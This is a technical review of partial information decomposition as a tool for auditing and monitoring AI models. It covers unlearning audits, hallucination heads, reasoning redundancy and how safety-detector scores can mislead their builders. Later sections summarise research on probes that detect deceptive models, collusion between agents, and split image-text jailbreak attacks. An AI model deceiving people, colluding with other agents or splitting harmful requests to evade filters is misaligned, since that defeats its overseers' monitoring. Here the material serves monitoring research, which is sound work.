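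Their audit feeds the same text to the model before and after unlearning. The two sources are the final-layer activations of the original and unlearned models, and the target is a yes-or-no label for whether the text belongs to the data the model should have forgotten. Information unique to the original model counts as "unlearned knowledge", and redundancy counts as "residual knowledge". They estimated redundancy with RINE, which trains a decoder on each source and penalises the two decoders for disagreeing.

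The main tests used versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The benchmarks were TOFU, which contains profiles of 200 invented authors, and MUSE, which contains BBC News articles and Harry Potter material. Before applying the decomposition, Goel and colleagues trained ordinary probes on each layer of the unlearned Llama models. After every major unlearning algorithm, the probes could still pick out the texts the models were meant to forget.

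The table shows the audit's results for Llama on TOFU. Forget quality is the standard score, which compares an unlearned model's outputs with those of a model trained without the forgotten data. The other columns are in bits, and the last is the sum of the two before it.

| Unlearning algorithm | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
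| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| None (retrained from scratch) | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

The retrained model is a useful control. It never saw the forgotten texts, and its near-zero score suggests that the probes weren't just recognising the texts' subject matter.

On Llama, ranking the algorithms by forget quality gives nearly the same order as ranking them by residual knowledge. The two orders differ more on Gemma, where RMU has much worse forget quality than NPO (0.56 versus 0.73) but leaves less residual knowledge (0.07 bits versus 0.23). For every model and algorithm, the residual values on MUSE are within 0.01 bits of those on TOFU, which is surprisingly close for such different datasets.

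The last column adds redundancy to the original model's unique information. This sum should equal I(Y;B), the information that the original model's activations B carry about the label Y. Every algorithm starts from the same original model, so the sum should be constant, but it rises from 0.63 to 0.89. The same happens on Gemma and Qwen. Perhaps RINE changed the original model's probe each time by training it to agree with a different partner, or perhaps the unique term includes some synergy. Either way, the values for unlearned knowledge could be wrong by about a quarter of a bit. The residual values don't depend on this subtraction.

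Goel and colleagues also compared residual knowledge with the success rates of two known attacks that recover forgotten data. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 for the first attack and 0.45 to 0.56 for the second, depending on the model family. A membership inference test, which uses a model's output probabilities to estimate whether the model was trained on a text, had lower correlations in all six comparisons, at 0.39 to 0.51 for the first attack and 0.24 to 0.44 for the second. The paper doesn't state how many data points each correlation uses, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance. It also doesn't give the correlation for the ordinary probes, which would have been the more informative comparison.

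### What residual knowledge measures

The paper describes its redundancy estimate as a lower bound and argues that this suits an audit, because a high value proves that the information is still there. But a low value, such as RMU's 0.08 bits, could mean either that little information remains or that logistic probes can't find what remains. The estimate also covers only the final layer, so it could miss information in earlier layers. Goel and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a value near zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning, although they acknowledge elsewhere that they can't give certified guarantees.

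Even a high value is less conclusive than it seems. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a standard model's final state identifies the whole text, and membership in the forgotten data depends only on the text. In exact terms, the original model therefore shares all the information about membership with any unlearned model, and with the retrained model too. If the label is evenly balanced, the true value for the retrained model is 1 bit, even though it was never trained on the forgotten data, and its 0.002 bits is only a lower bound.

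The audit measures how much information a simple probe can extract, and the result is meaningful only when compared with that of a retrained model. An auditor usually won't have a retrained model, because the purpose of unlearning is to avoid retraining.

The original model's contribution to the calculation is also unclear. A privacy audit needs to measure the information about Y that the unlearned model still contains, I(Y;U), where U is that model's activations. This equals the redundancy plus the unlearned model's unique information. Goel and colleagues expect the unique information to shrink but don't report it. If it is zero, residual knowledge equals I(Y;U), which a probe on the unlearned model alone would measure.

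The decomposition could in principle separate old traces from new marks left by unlearning, but not if the target is a yes-or-no membership label. Suppose the original model's activations reveal the forgotten texts because it memorised them, and the unlearned model's activations reveal them because it has learned to refuse questions about them. Both sources then provide the same bit, so redundancy is 1 bit. The audit would count this as residual knowledge even if none of the memorised content had survived. A better target would be the content itself, such as the correct answer to a question about an author.

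### Declining to answer

Goel and colleagues turned the audit into a score for single questions. Let p₁ be the probability that a probe on the original model gives to the question being about forgotten data, and p₂ the same for a probe on the unlearned model. The risk score is

½(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − |p₁ − p₂|).

The score is high when both probes are confident and agree. For one question about a forgotten author, p₁ was 0.92 and p₂ was 0.85, giving a score of 0.82. For another, p₁ was 0.95 but p₂ was 0.17, and the score was 0.12. The system declines to answer when the score exceeds a threshold, and a threshold of 0.48 worked best.

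On Llama, this raised forget quality by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the unlearning algorithm, and changed general usefulness by at most 0.02. With RMU, forget quality rose from 0.72 to 0.83. Declining when the model was uncertain about its next word raised forget quality only to 0.77.

This score is closer to a plain probe than to a redundancy. Goel and colleagues explain that they couldn't use redundancy itself because calculating it for a question requires knowing the true label. If the first probe gives a probability of 1 that a question concerns forgotten data (p₁ = 1), the score is ½p₂(1 + p₂), which exceeds 0.48 exactly when p₂ exceeds 0.6. If p₁ is 0, the score can't exceed 0.125, so the system always answers. Roughly, then, the first probe filters by topic and the second determines whether the system answers. The study doesn't test either probe alone, and next-word uncertainty is a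 weak baseline because it isn't designed to detect forgotten data.

Computing p₁ also requires running the original model on every question, so a company would have to keep the model it was trying to replace. The evidence that the score helps is an improvement in forget quality, a measure that the paper elsewhere criticises as misleading.

### Synergy heads and hallucination

A model that answers questions about images sometimes describes things that aren't there. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces these hallucinations to attention heads that use both the image and the text. Its method, HEAL, appeared in September 2026.

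HEAL first discards heads whose output makes almost no difference to their layer. For each remaining head, it replaces the image tokens with random noise, then the text tokens, then both, and measures how far the direction of the head's output moves each time. If D is the size of the change, the scores are

image contribution = D(both replaced) − D(text replaced)

text contribution = D(both replaced) − D(image replaced)

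interaction = D(image replaced) + D(text replaced) − D(both replaced).

These formulas resemble a decomposition, but D is a geometric distance between two outputs, not an amount of information. The calculation has no target and no probability distribution over inputs. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the interaction score isn't true synergy. If the distances matched the corresponding mutual informations, the score would equal synergy minus redundancy, which is the co-information with its sign reversed. Xiu and colleagues, by contrast, estimated BROJA's atoms for a model's answers, which gives a formal decomposition of a whole dataset but no value for a single word.

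The name "synergy head" is misleading too, because HEAL chooses these heads by checking that neither the image nor the text contribution is unusually dominant, and doesn't use the interaction score. Suppose a head's output is the sum of an image part, a text part and a constant part, all of equal length and at right angles to each other, and that replacing an input removes its part. The image and text contributions are then 0.12 each and the interaction is −0.03. HEAL would normally class this as a synergy head, although it only adds its inputs together.

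Qin and colleagues examined about 9,000 tokens from 50 image captions. In synergy heads, the average image and text shares were 0.43 and 0.54 for correct tokens, compared with 0.28 and 0.62 for hallucinated ones. The shift towards text also appeared when they replaced the inputs with zeros, another kind of noise, or tokens from other examples.

To correct the imbalance, HEAL rescales what each synergy head takes from the image and the text until the image share reaches a chosen target, usually between 0.4 and 0.6. These are the results in percent, without and with HEAL:

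| Model | Captions that mention an absent object (CHAIR) | Accuracy on whether an object is present (POPE) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 → 36.9 | 84.0 → 88.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 29.9 → 24.6 | 84.7 → 89.0 |
| InternVL-7B | 46.6 → 39.2 | 86.2 → 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.2 → 23.3 | 88.4 → 89.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 25.0 → 23.1 | 87.6 → 88.9 |

On another benchmark, MMHal-Bench, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B improved only slightly, from a hallucination rate of 17.5% to 16.6%.

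To support their claim that the imbalance causes hallucinations, Qin and colleagues varied the target image share. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality, LLaVA-1.5 scored 72.5 with no intervention, 72.1 with a low target of 0.3, and 75.2 with a target of 0.6.

Their CHAIR results, however, suggest that most of the benefit on this benchmark comes from something other than restoring a healthy balance, perhaps from making the heads more uniform. If the balance were what mattered, an image share of 0.3 shouldn't help much, because it is close to what they measured for hallucinated tokens. Yet it cut LLaVA-1.5's rate of false captions from 51.0% to 39.0%, about 85% of the improvement that the best setting achieved. The proportion was similar for Qwen2.5-VL. Rescaling randomly chosen heads would have been a good control, but the study doesn't include it.

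An advantage of HEAL for monitoring is that it gives a value for each head at each token without labels. But Qin and colleagues used it only to reduce hallucinations. They didn't test how many hallucinated tokens the image share would detect at a given false-alarm rate, or whether a probe on the same heads would detect more.

### Repetition in written reasoning

Reasoning models often write long solutions that go over the same ground several times. SLIDER, which Halder and colleagues released in October 2026, tries to find the repetitive steps. The sources are the current step and all the earlier steps together, and the target is the final answer. It uses BROJA to compute

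score = redundancy − η × (the larger of the current step's unique information and the synergy),

where η is a multiplier of at least 1. A positive score means that the step mostly repeats answer-relevant information from earlier steps.

SLIDER uses a small separate language model to turn the written steps of a solution into vectors, and doesn't use the activations of the model that wrote them. It would therefore work equally well on a solution written by a person. It can't detect reasoning that a model does internally and leaves out of its text, which is the kind developers most need new monitors for.

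Halder and colleagues tested the score on the redundancy section of PRMBench, about 750 problems in which each step has a label. They set the threshold on one part of the data and tested it on another. Accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 51.6% for a measure of how similar the step's text is to the earlier text, and 48.4% for a measure of how much the step reduces uncertainty about the next word. The gain of over 10 points is over weak baselines, since always giving the more common label would score at least 50%. The paper doesn't report what share of the test steps are repetitive, but if it is below 38%, always answering "not repetitive" would be more accurate than SLIDER.

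The estimates rest on very few samples. With 10 clusters for each of the three variables, the probability table has 1,000 cells, but SLIDER's 50 variants of a solution can fill at most 50 of them. Even if the steps and the answer were unrelated and the clusters were equally common, simple counting would give about 2.8 bits of joint information, out of a maximum of 3.3.

Even with 1,000 variants, which Halder and colleagues used for a few demonstration problems, the result can depend on the number of clusters. In one problem, James runs some number of miles a day, five days a week, at 10 miles an hour, and the question is how many hours he runs each week. In the fifth step of its solution, the model QwQ-32B double-checks its answer. These are the atoms for that step in bits, with the score for η = 1.25, the value that Halder and colleagues used for this problem:

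| Clusters | Redundancy | Unique to current step | Synergy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.628 | 0.382 | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| 15 | 0.710 | 0.462 | 0.223 | 0.133 |
| 20 | 0.699 | 0.565 | 0.242 | −0.008 |

With 20 clusters, the order of the atoms stays the same, but SLIDER no longer classifies the step as repetitive. Halder and colleagues describe the overall pattern as stable, which doesn't hold for the classification.

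This problem also shows how much the clustering affects the result. The answer is always half the daily mileage, which the first step states, so strictly no later step can add unique information about the answer. SLIDER still gives the fourth step 0.71 bits of unique information, because that step states the answer itself and its clusters follow the answer more closely. This value reflects the text encoder and the clusters rather than the information in the steps, though it may still be a sensible way to define progress.

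For a whole solution, Halder and colleagues count the steps with positive scores. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, this count had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.95 with the solution's length, depending on the model. Some correlation is inevitable, since a longer solution usually has more steps to count.

They also trained a smaller model on solutions with different average counts. Lower counts led to shorter solutions, and accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 89.5%. They don't compare this with choosing the shorter solutions for training, which would take much less computation. SLIDER took about three minutes to analyse each GSM8K solution by QwQ-32B and ten minutes for harder competition problems, so it is too slow for live monitoring.

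Halder, Zhang and Dutta's earlier version of the work, *Interpreting Chain-of-thought Reasoning via Partial Information Decomposition*, also aimed to detect incorrect steps. In the October paper's tests on simple arithmetic, adding random errors to a step reduced its unique information about the answer. But the researchers kept the correct answer as the target, which a monitor looking for mistakes in a new problem wouldn't have.

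### The missing comparison with plain probes

The three studies differ in almost every respect except that none of them compares its score with a plain probe on the same data:

| | Goel and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Halder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Activations before and after unlearning | Image and text tokens | Earlier steps and current step, as text |
| Target | Whether a text belongs to the forgotten data | None | Final answer |
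| Measure | Approximation of Griffith and colleagues' strict measure | None | BROJA |
| Estimator | RINE with logistic probes | Distances after replacing inputs with noise | Counts of clustered text vectors |
| Baselines | Membership inference and next-word uncertainty | Other methods of reducing hallucination | Text similarity and next-word uncertainty |
| Held-out test | Yes for ordinary probes, not stated for redundancy | Settings chosen on one model, then reused on related ones | Yes |
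| Plain probe on the same data | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |

The comparison would be easy to make because all three studies have suitable labels. Goel and colleagues could decline questions using p₂ alone and compare forget quality when both methods decline equally often. Qin and colleagues could train a probe on the outputs of the synergy heads to separate hallucinated tokens from correct ones. For SLIDER, a small classifier could be trained on the vectors for the current and earlier steps, with the PRMBench labels used to set SLIDER's threshold. If a plain probe did as well, the decomposition might still help people understand the result, but it wouldn't improve detection.

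*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. It presents FlowGuard, a detector for attacks that divide a harmful request between an image and a text so that each looks harmless alone. One would expect synergy in such cases. For each request, FlowGuard takes the model's prediction from the full input and checks it against the predictions it gets with only the words or only the picture. It learns the normal pattern from safe examples and flags departures from it.

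Across all attacks, FlowGuard's AUROC was 0.942. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. In one set of tests with three divided attacks, 87 to 96% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 42 to 53% with a baseline that used the model's raw embeddings, and 8 to 9% with FlowGuard. Comparing the separate and joint predictions seems to help a great deal, at least against that baseline, though a probe trained on labelled attacks would be a harder test. FlowGuard isn't a formal decomposition, since *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* describes its features only as "inspired by" PID. It detects harmful requests from users rather than misbehaviour by the model.

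### Deception and sabotage

No published detector of deception or sabotage appears to use partial information decomposition. Existing detectors use probes or other ways of comparing activations.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes to detect when a model was arguing for a plausible but wrong answer to a factual question. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were 70 to 80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% accurate on the reasoning versions. The researchers then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in some larger models. This is a direct way to look for backup signals that doesn't require a definition of redundancy.

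Probes do less well in unfamiliar settings. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tried to use a model's unfinished reasoning to predict when it would commit to deceiving. In environments the detector hadn't trained on, raw activations gave an AUROC of 0.645 to 0.714. Features describing where the model attends gave 0.641 to 0.729 and did better on three of the four models. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, so this task would be a good test of whether features from a decomposition improve detection.

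Detecting collusion between agents is another natural application, because the evidence may be spread across several models. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) look for content that a pair of agents share in an internal representation called the J-space. Their method needs no labels and keeps 85% of the above-chance AUROC of supervised probes. If the probes scored 0.90, for example, it would score 0.84. The method doesn't calculate any atoms, though the shared content it looks for seems similar to redundancy.

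*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) uses mutual information between pairs of agents to find groups with related internal representations. It acknowledges that this can miss synergy or redundancy among three or more agents. A decomposition could in principle detect these, but the number of atoms grows quickly with each additional agent. The paper recommends the pairwise method only for flagging possible coalitions, which people would then investigate in other ways.

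## What disagreement between definitions predicts

Nobody has compared a monitor built on the decomposition with a plain probe, so predictions about how such a monitor would fail have to come mainly from the definitions. The definitions disagree, but only within calculable limits.

### How far nonnegative measures can disagree

With two sources, the value of redundancy (R) fixes the other three atoms. If no atom can be negative, R must meet four conditions:

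- R ≥ 0.
- R ≤ I(X₁;Y), or the first source's unique information would be negative.
- R ≤ I(X₂;Y), or the second source's would be.
- R ≥ I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y), or synergy would be negative.

The right-hand side of the last condition is the co-information, so the four conditions combine into

max{0, co-information} ≤ R ≤ min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}.

*Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) calls bounds of this kind trivial, because they follow from the three basic equations. They are still useful. Synergy equals redundancy minus co-information, so its range has the same width as the range for redundancy. That width is the smallest of four classical quantities:

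min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y), I(X₁;Y|X₂), I(X₂;Y|X₁)}.

The choice of measure therefore hardly matters if one source is nearly uninformative, or if one source adds almost nothing to the other. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas apply this to people working with an AI. On questions that the AI can't solve alone, its answers carry almost no information about the outcome, so redundancy must be close to zero. They call MMI an upper bound on "every valid redundancy measure", but this is true only of measures that keep every atom nonnegative.

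*A comparison of partial information decompositions* (Kay, Schulz and Phillips, 2022) includes an example with a simulated brain cell. One group of inputs carried 0.74 bits about the number of spikes the cell fired, the other carried 0.16, and the two together carried 1.54. Nonnegative measures can differ by at most 0.16 bits here, or about 10% of the total. Synergy was 52% of the total under BROJA and 47% under I_dep. It was 72% under the shared exclusions measure and 76% under the specificity and ambiguity measure, both of which allow negative atoms.

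Someone building a monitor will often face a wider range than this. In the most useful pairs of components, each component carries a lot of information about harm and also adds something to the other, and all four quantities are large.

### Why BROJA gives the least and MMI the most

MMI sets redundancy at the top of the range, so no nonnegative measure can give more redundancy or more synergy. BROJA isn't always at the bottom. It gives the least only among nonnegative, continuous measures whose redundancy and unique information depend on nothing except how each source relates to the target. The proof by Bertschinger and colleagues goes as follows:

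1. Consider every distribution Q that has the same two source–target relations as the true one. Redundancy and both unique atoms have the same values in all of them, so only synergy can vary.
2. In each Q, synergy is the joint information minus the other three atoms. Since it can't be negative, those three atoms can't add up to more than J, the smallest joint information in any Q.
3. By the basic equations, the three atoms add up to I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − R. It follows that R ≥ I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − J.
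4. The right-hand side is the largest co-information in any Q, which is BROJA's redundancy.

The true co-information doesn't depend on the measure, so the measure with the least redundancy also has the least synergy. I_dep can give lower values of both than BROJA because it also uses the relation between the sources.

If both sources relate to the target in exactly the same way, BROJA and MMI give the same value, and every other measure covered by the proof must give it too. Neither source then has unique information, and these measures count as synergy everything the second source adds.

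### Two detectors with independent mistakes

The two witnesses from the coin example can stand for two detectors, each 90% accurate on a balanced harm label, with independent mistakes. Each carries 0.531 bits about the label and the two together carry 0.742, so a nonnegative measure can put redundancy anywhere from 0.320 to 0.531 bits and synergy anywhere from 0 to 0.211. These are the atoms in bits:

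| Measure | Redundancy | Unique to each detector | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi and I_dep | 0.320 | 0.211 | 0 |
| I_min, MMI and BROJA | 0.531 | 0 | 0.211 |
| CCS | 0.578 | −0.047 | 0.258 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.588 | −0.057 | 0.269 |
| Specificity and ambiguity | 0.816 | −0.285 | 0.496 |

A "harmful" verdict from either detector multiplies the odds of harm by 9, and a "harmless" verdict divides them by 9, whatever the other detector reports. The detectors therefore don't interact in any ordinary sense. The odds are 81 to 1 if both report harm and even if they disagree. The verdicts add on a log-odds scale, so a logistic probe that reads both outputs can match an ideal observer exactly. The second detector helps by averaging out some of the first one's noise, yet MMI and BROJA both give 0.211 bits of synergy. The two definitions have to agree here because both detectors relate to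 the label in the same way.

### Predicted failures and the evidence for them

Differences like these predict at least six ways in which a monitor could mislead its builder. All six follow from the mathematics, but researchers have seen only some of them in data:

| Failure | Property responsible | Evidence beyond the derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated backup | Redundancy ignores how the sources relate to each other | None |
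| Noise averaging read as interaction | Synergy includes any gain from combining sources | Simulations |
| Values that change with the labels | More detail in the target can lower redundancy | None |
| Unique information that switches source | Only the stronger source can have any | Simulations |
| Negative atoms that cancel | Atoms are averages of positive and negative values | Negative atoms in real neurons, but no test of a monitor |
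| Jumps after small changes | The measure is discontinuous | None |

Liardi and colleagues compared the measures only mathematically. The studies of attention heads by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues each used a single measure, so they couldn't reveal disagreements either.

### Overstated backup

BROJA, MMI and I_min give the same redundancy whether or not two detectors make their mistakes together. Here are three pairs of detectors, all 90% accurate:

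| Relation between mistakes | Cases where both are wrong | Joint information | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second detector copies the first | 10% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Mistakes are independent | 1% | 0.742 | 0.531 | 0.211 |
| Mistakes never coincide | 0% | 0.800 | 0.531 | 0.269 |

A builder who treats redundancy as a measure of backup would rate these pairs equally, though the first pair does not protect against the first detector's mistakes. In this example, synergy is the better measure of backup because it rises as shared mistakes become rarer.

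I_dep distinguishes the copied detectors from the independent ones, but it gives the pair whose mistakes never coincide the same 0.320 bits of redundancy as the independent pair. The measure of Lyu and colleagues gives 0.320 bits for all three pairs because its redundancy doesn't depend on how the actual sources relate to each other. This results in a synergy of −0.211 bits for the copied pair.

The same problem arises with Gaussian variables. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (Barrett, 2014) showed that for a single Gaussian target, redundancy under several measures doesn't depend on the correlation between the sources.

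Builders don't need a decomposition to check whether two detectors back each other up. They can count the labelled harmful conversations that both detectors miss, then disable or attack one detector and count how many the other still catches.

### Noise averaging read as interaction

A monitor that raises an alarm when synergy rises might be reacting only to noise. If the two detectors with independent mistakes are each 99% accurate, MMI and BROJA give 0.06 bits of synergy. If their accuracy falls to 90%, synergy rises to 0.21 bits. An alarm set at 0.1 bits would go off, although the way the two signals combine hasn't changed. Simulations by Van Santen and colleagues showed the same effect. MMI gave synergy in most of their systems that had no interaction term.

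*On the Structure of Information* (2024) offers a general explanation of why measures disagree. It argues that they rely on an assumption that can't hold exactly, and that each measure assigns the resulting error to redundancy or synergy slightly differently. It proposes a decomposition in which no term comes from subtracting another.

Changing the measure won't always solve the problem, because some synergy without interaction appears under every nonnegative measure. One of Barrett's examples has two unrelated Gaussian sources that are equally correlated with the target. Suppose each explains a quarter of the target's variance and the two together explain half. Each then carries 0.208 bits about the target and the pair carries 0.5, so synergy must be at least 0.085 bits. The bits don't add up the way the explained variance does, because information depends on the logarithm of the remaining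 variance.

To test for interaction directly, a builder can train two probes on the same pair of signals. One can only add the signals, while the other also has a term for their product. If the second probe isn't better on new data, there is no evidence of that kind of interaction, whatever the synergy value. In the lying example, the second probe would do better, because whether two bits match depends on their product.

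### Values that change with the labels

In the AND gate from earlier, a conversation is harmful only if it concerns a dangerous pathogen and the user wants production instructions. A safety team could label the same conversations in three ways. BROJA gives these values in bits:

| Label | Redundancy | Unique to each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether both conditions hold | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
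| How many conditions hold | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Which conditions hold | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each label contains all the information in the one above it, and the activations are the same throughout. Yet synergy doubles when the team introduces a severity scale and disappears when it records the conditions separately. Someone comparing scores from before and after a label change could wrongly conclude that the model's internal organisation had changed.

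MMI's redundancy rises from 0.311 to 0.5 to 1 bit as the labels become more detailed, but its synergy also doubles to 1 bit at the first step and then stays there. The impossibility theorems show that no measure that keeps every atom nonnegative can satisfy a chain rule connecting the three rows.

*Continuity and Additivity Properties of Information Decompositions* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) proved that under I_min, MMI and I_dep, the redundancy of two independent systems taken together can exceed the sum of their separate redundancies. In the earlier Gaussian example with a two-part target, MMI gives 0.5 bits of redundancy for each part separately, but 2.16 bits for both parts together. BROJA gives a total of 1 bit either way, and is the only measure in the paper's comparison that is both continuous and additive.

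Before changing its labels, a team should compute the atoms on the same data under both the old and new labeling schemes. If a conclusion holds under one reasonable scheme but not another, it depends on the labels as well as the model.

### Unique information that switches source

MMI always assigns the weaker source zero unique information, and BROJA does the same whenever that source is equivalent to a noisy version of the stronger one.

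Suppose one detector is 90% accurate, the other is 89% accurate, and their mistakes are independent. Both measures give the first detector 0.031 bits of unique information and the second none. If retraining swaps their accuracies, the unique information moves to the second detector. The values change smoothly, because the unique information is close to zero when the detectors are nearly equal, but a trivial change in accuracy can make the statement "only the first detector has unique information" false.

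It would be a mistake to remove the 89% detector as superfluous, because it adds 0.197 bits to what the first detector provides. MMI and BROJA count all 0.197 bits as synergy.

Pakman and colleagues observed the switch in a simulated neuron whose output was a smooth function of a weighted sum of two inputs. They kept one weight at 0.5 and varied the other. The input with the larger weight had all the unique information, and redundancy and synergy both peaked where the weights were equal. Nothing special happens in the neuron at that point, so the peaks come from how BROJA divides the information.

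A builder would do better to calculate how much information each source adds when the other is known. Repeating that calculation on separate samples and separately trained copies of the model would show whether a difference between the sources is stable.

### Negative atoms that cancel

For the two independent detectors, the shared exclusions measure gives the first detector −0.057 bits of unique information. This small average comes from much larger values:

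| First detector | Second detector | Share of cases | Information unique to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 81% | +0.10 |
| Right | Wrong | 9% | +0.85 |
| Wrong | Right | 9% | −2.32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1% | −0.69 |

The positive cases contribute 0.158 bits to the average and the negative ones −0.216. A team that saw only the average could conclude that the first detector has almost no effect of its own. It might also miss a change that made both helpful and misleading cases more common. Reporting the two contributions separately would reveal this, but the team would need the true labels to calculate them.

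Kay and colleagues found large negative atoms in recordings from 15 rat neurons. They injected current into each neuron's cell body and into a distant branch, and treated the two currents as sources of information about the number of spikes. Under the specificity and ambiguity measure, the median unique information from the distant branch was −68% of the total, and the median synergy was 112%. Under the shared exclusions measure, the medians were −24% and 65%. These definitions allow negative values, so a builder can't read the percentages as shares of a whole.

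### Jumps after small changes

Rauh and colleagues constructed an example in which redundancy drops to zero after an arbitrarily small change. To translate it to a monitor, suppose conversations are equally often of low, medium and high severity. Two detectors never fire at low severity, always fire at high severity, and fire half the time at medium severity. Kolchinsky's measure gives them 0.667 bits of redundancy. If one detector instead fires on 50.01% of medium-severity conversations, the redundancy becomes zero.

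Two real detectors would almost never match exactly, so this measure would nearly always be zero for them. Rounding the firing rates before the calculation could raise it to 0.667 bits. An alarm based on this measure could therefore go off after a harmless update.

BROJA can't jump like this. Rauh and colleagues show that if the label is yes-or-no and the absolute changes in all the probabilities add up to ε, its unique information changes by at most 2.5ε bits, plus a term that shrinks to zero with ε. But BROJA, MMI, I_min and I_dep all have kinks, where the rate of change shifts suddenly. A trend in the score over several model updates may therefore change suddenly when nothing unusual has happened inside the model.

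A builder can look for jumps in the score by changing the estimated probabilities slightly and recalculating it. The changes should be about as large as the differences in these probabilities between two versions of the model that behave alike.

### When agreement means little

Some measures have to agree under certain assumptions, so agreement between them is not always the sign of robustness that researchers sometimes take it to be. Barrett proved that I_min, BROJA and MMI are identical for Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target. In that case, the weaker source has the same relationship to the target as a noisy copy of the stronger source would. BROJA therefore gives the weaker source no unique information, just as MMI does, and I_min lies between the two. If a researcher fits a Gaussian model with a single target, these three measures will agree whatever the data.

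The agreement can end when the target has several dimensions, as a later activation does. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) gives exact formulas for this case:

U₁ = ½ Σ max{0, log₂ λᵢ}

U₂ = ½ Σ max{0, −log₂ λᵢ}

Each λᵢ compares how much uncertainty the two sources leave along one direction of the target, and is above 1 when the first source leaves less. Under BROJA, unlike under MMI, both sources can therefore have unique information, each about different directions. The paper also proves that a Gaussian distribution attains BROJA's minimum, as Venkatesh and colleagues had conjectured.

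Even outside the Gaussian case, agreement between measures means little if the measures are similar. *Claims of emergence* describes a study by Riedl in which groups of ten language model agents proposed numbers that had to sum to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether their sum was too high or too low. As one of several robustness checks, the study used two redundancy measures, I_min and MMI. Both assign redundancy to independent sources in the two-bit copy, and Liardi and colleagues place them in the same compact group.

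The shared weakness matters for one test in *Claims of emergence* that takes two agents' current states as the sources and their joint next state as the target. If the agents never interact and each repeats its own random bit, this is the two-bit copy, so I_min and MMI both give 1 bit of synergy, while BROJA and I_dep give none. The study also controlled for how predictable each agent is over time, which addresses this problem more directly than a second, similar measure does.

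A stronger check would use both ends of the admissible range. If the lower end for synergy is above a threshold, synergy is above that threshold under every nonnegative measure. A comparison between two conditions passes the check if the lowest possible synergy in one exceeds the highest possible synergy in the other. This test is strict, but a result that passes it doesn't depend on which nonnegative measure is used.

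*Claims of emergence* also states that many formulations have agreed in practical scenarios. Kay and colleagues' recordings are a useful counterexample. They compared each neuron before and after applying baclofen, a drug that inhibits the distant branch. These are the median results, as percentages of the total information:

| Measure | Synergy before the drug | Change in synergy | Change in redundancy |
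|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | 38.6 | −14.9 | −7.4 |
| I_dep | 32.2 | −10.6 | −2.5 |
| CCS | 34.3 | −9.9 | −2.4 |
| Specificity and ambiguity | 112.4 | −6.5 | +2.5 |
| Shared exclusions | 65.1 | −4.3 | +2.7 |

All five measures showed a statistically significant fall in synergy. Much of this agreement comes from the difference between synergy and redundancy, which is the same under every measure. The median of that difference fell from 26.9% to 13.6% of the total.

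Redundancy fell significantly under BROJA, I_dep and CCS, did not change significantly under the specificity and ambiguity measure, and rose significantly under the shared exclusions measure. A monitor that tracked redundancy in these neurons would therefore have reported a loss of backup if it used BROJA and a gain if it used shared exclusions.

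## Signals that need no definition of redundancy

Co-information and several other quantities don't depend on how redundancy is defined. They come from entropies, the errors of trained probes or experiments on the model.

### What one component adds to another

The simplest such signal is conditional mutual information, I(X₁;Y|X₂), which is the unique information in X₁ plus the synergy. A builder who already has a detector on X₂ and is considering adding X₁ needs only this sum, not its separate parts. The drawback is having to estimate I(X₁,X₂;Y), the term with the largest sampling error.

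The sum can't show how the components work together. It is 1 bit both when X₁ alone determines a balanced label and X₂ is useless, and when the label is the XOR of X₁ and X₂. Computing I(X₁;Y) separates these extremes, but not the cases in between, such as the two witnesses with independent mistakes.

Conditioning on everything else also hides backups. If two heads are perfect copies, each adds no information once the other is known, so a builder who removed every component with a value of zero would remove both.

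### O-information

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, introduced a measure of balance for larger groups. It combines two older quantities:

TC = Σⱼ H(Xⱼ) − H(X)

DTC = H(X) − Σⱼ H(Xⱼ|X₋ⱼ)

Here X is the whole group and X₋ⱼ is the group without variable j. Total correlation (TC) is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Dual total correlation (DTC) is the joint entropy minus the sum of each variable's entropy given all the others. O-information is the difference, Ω = TC − DTC, which is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does.

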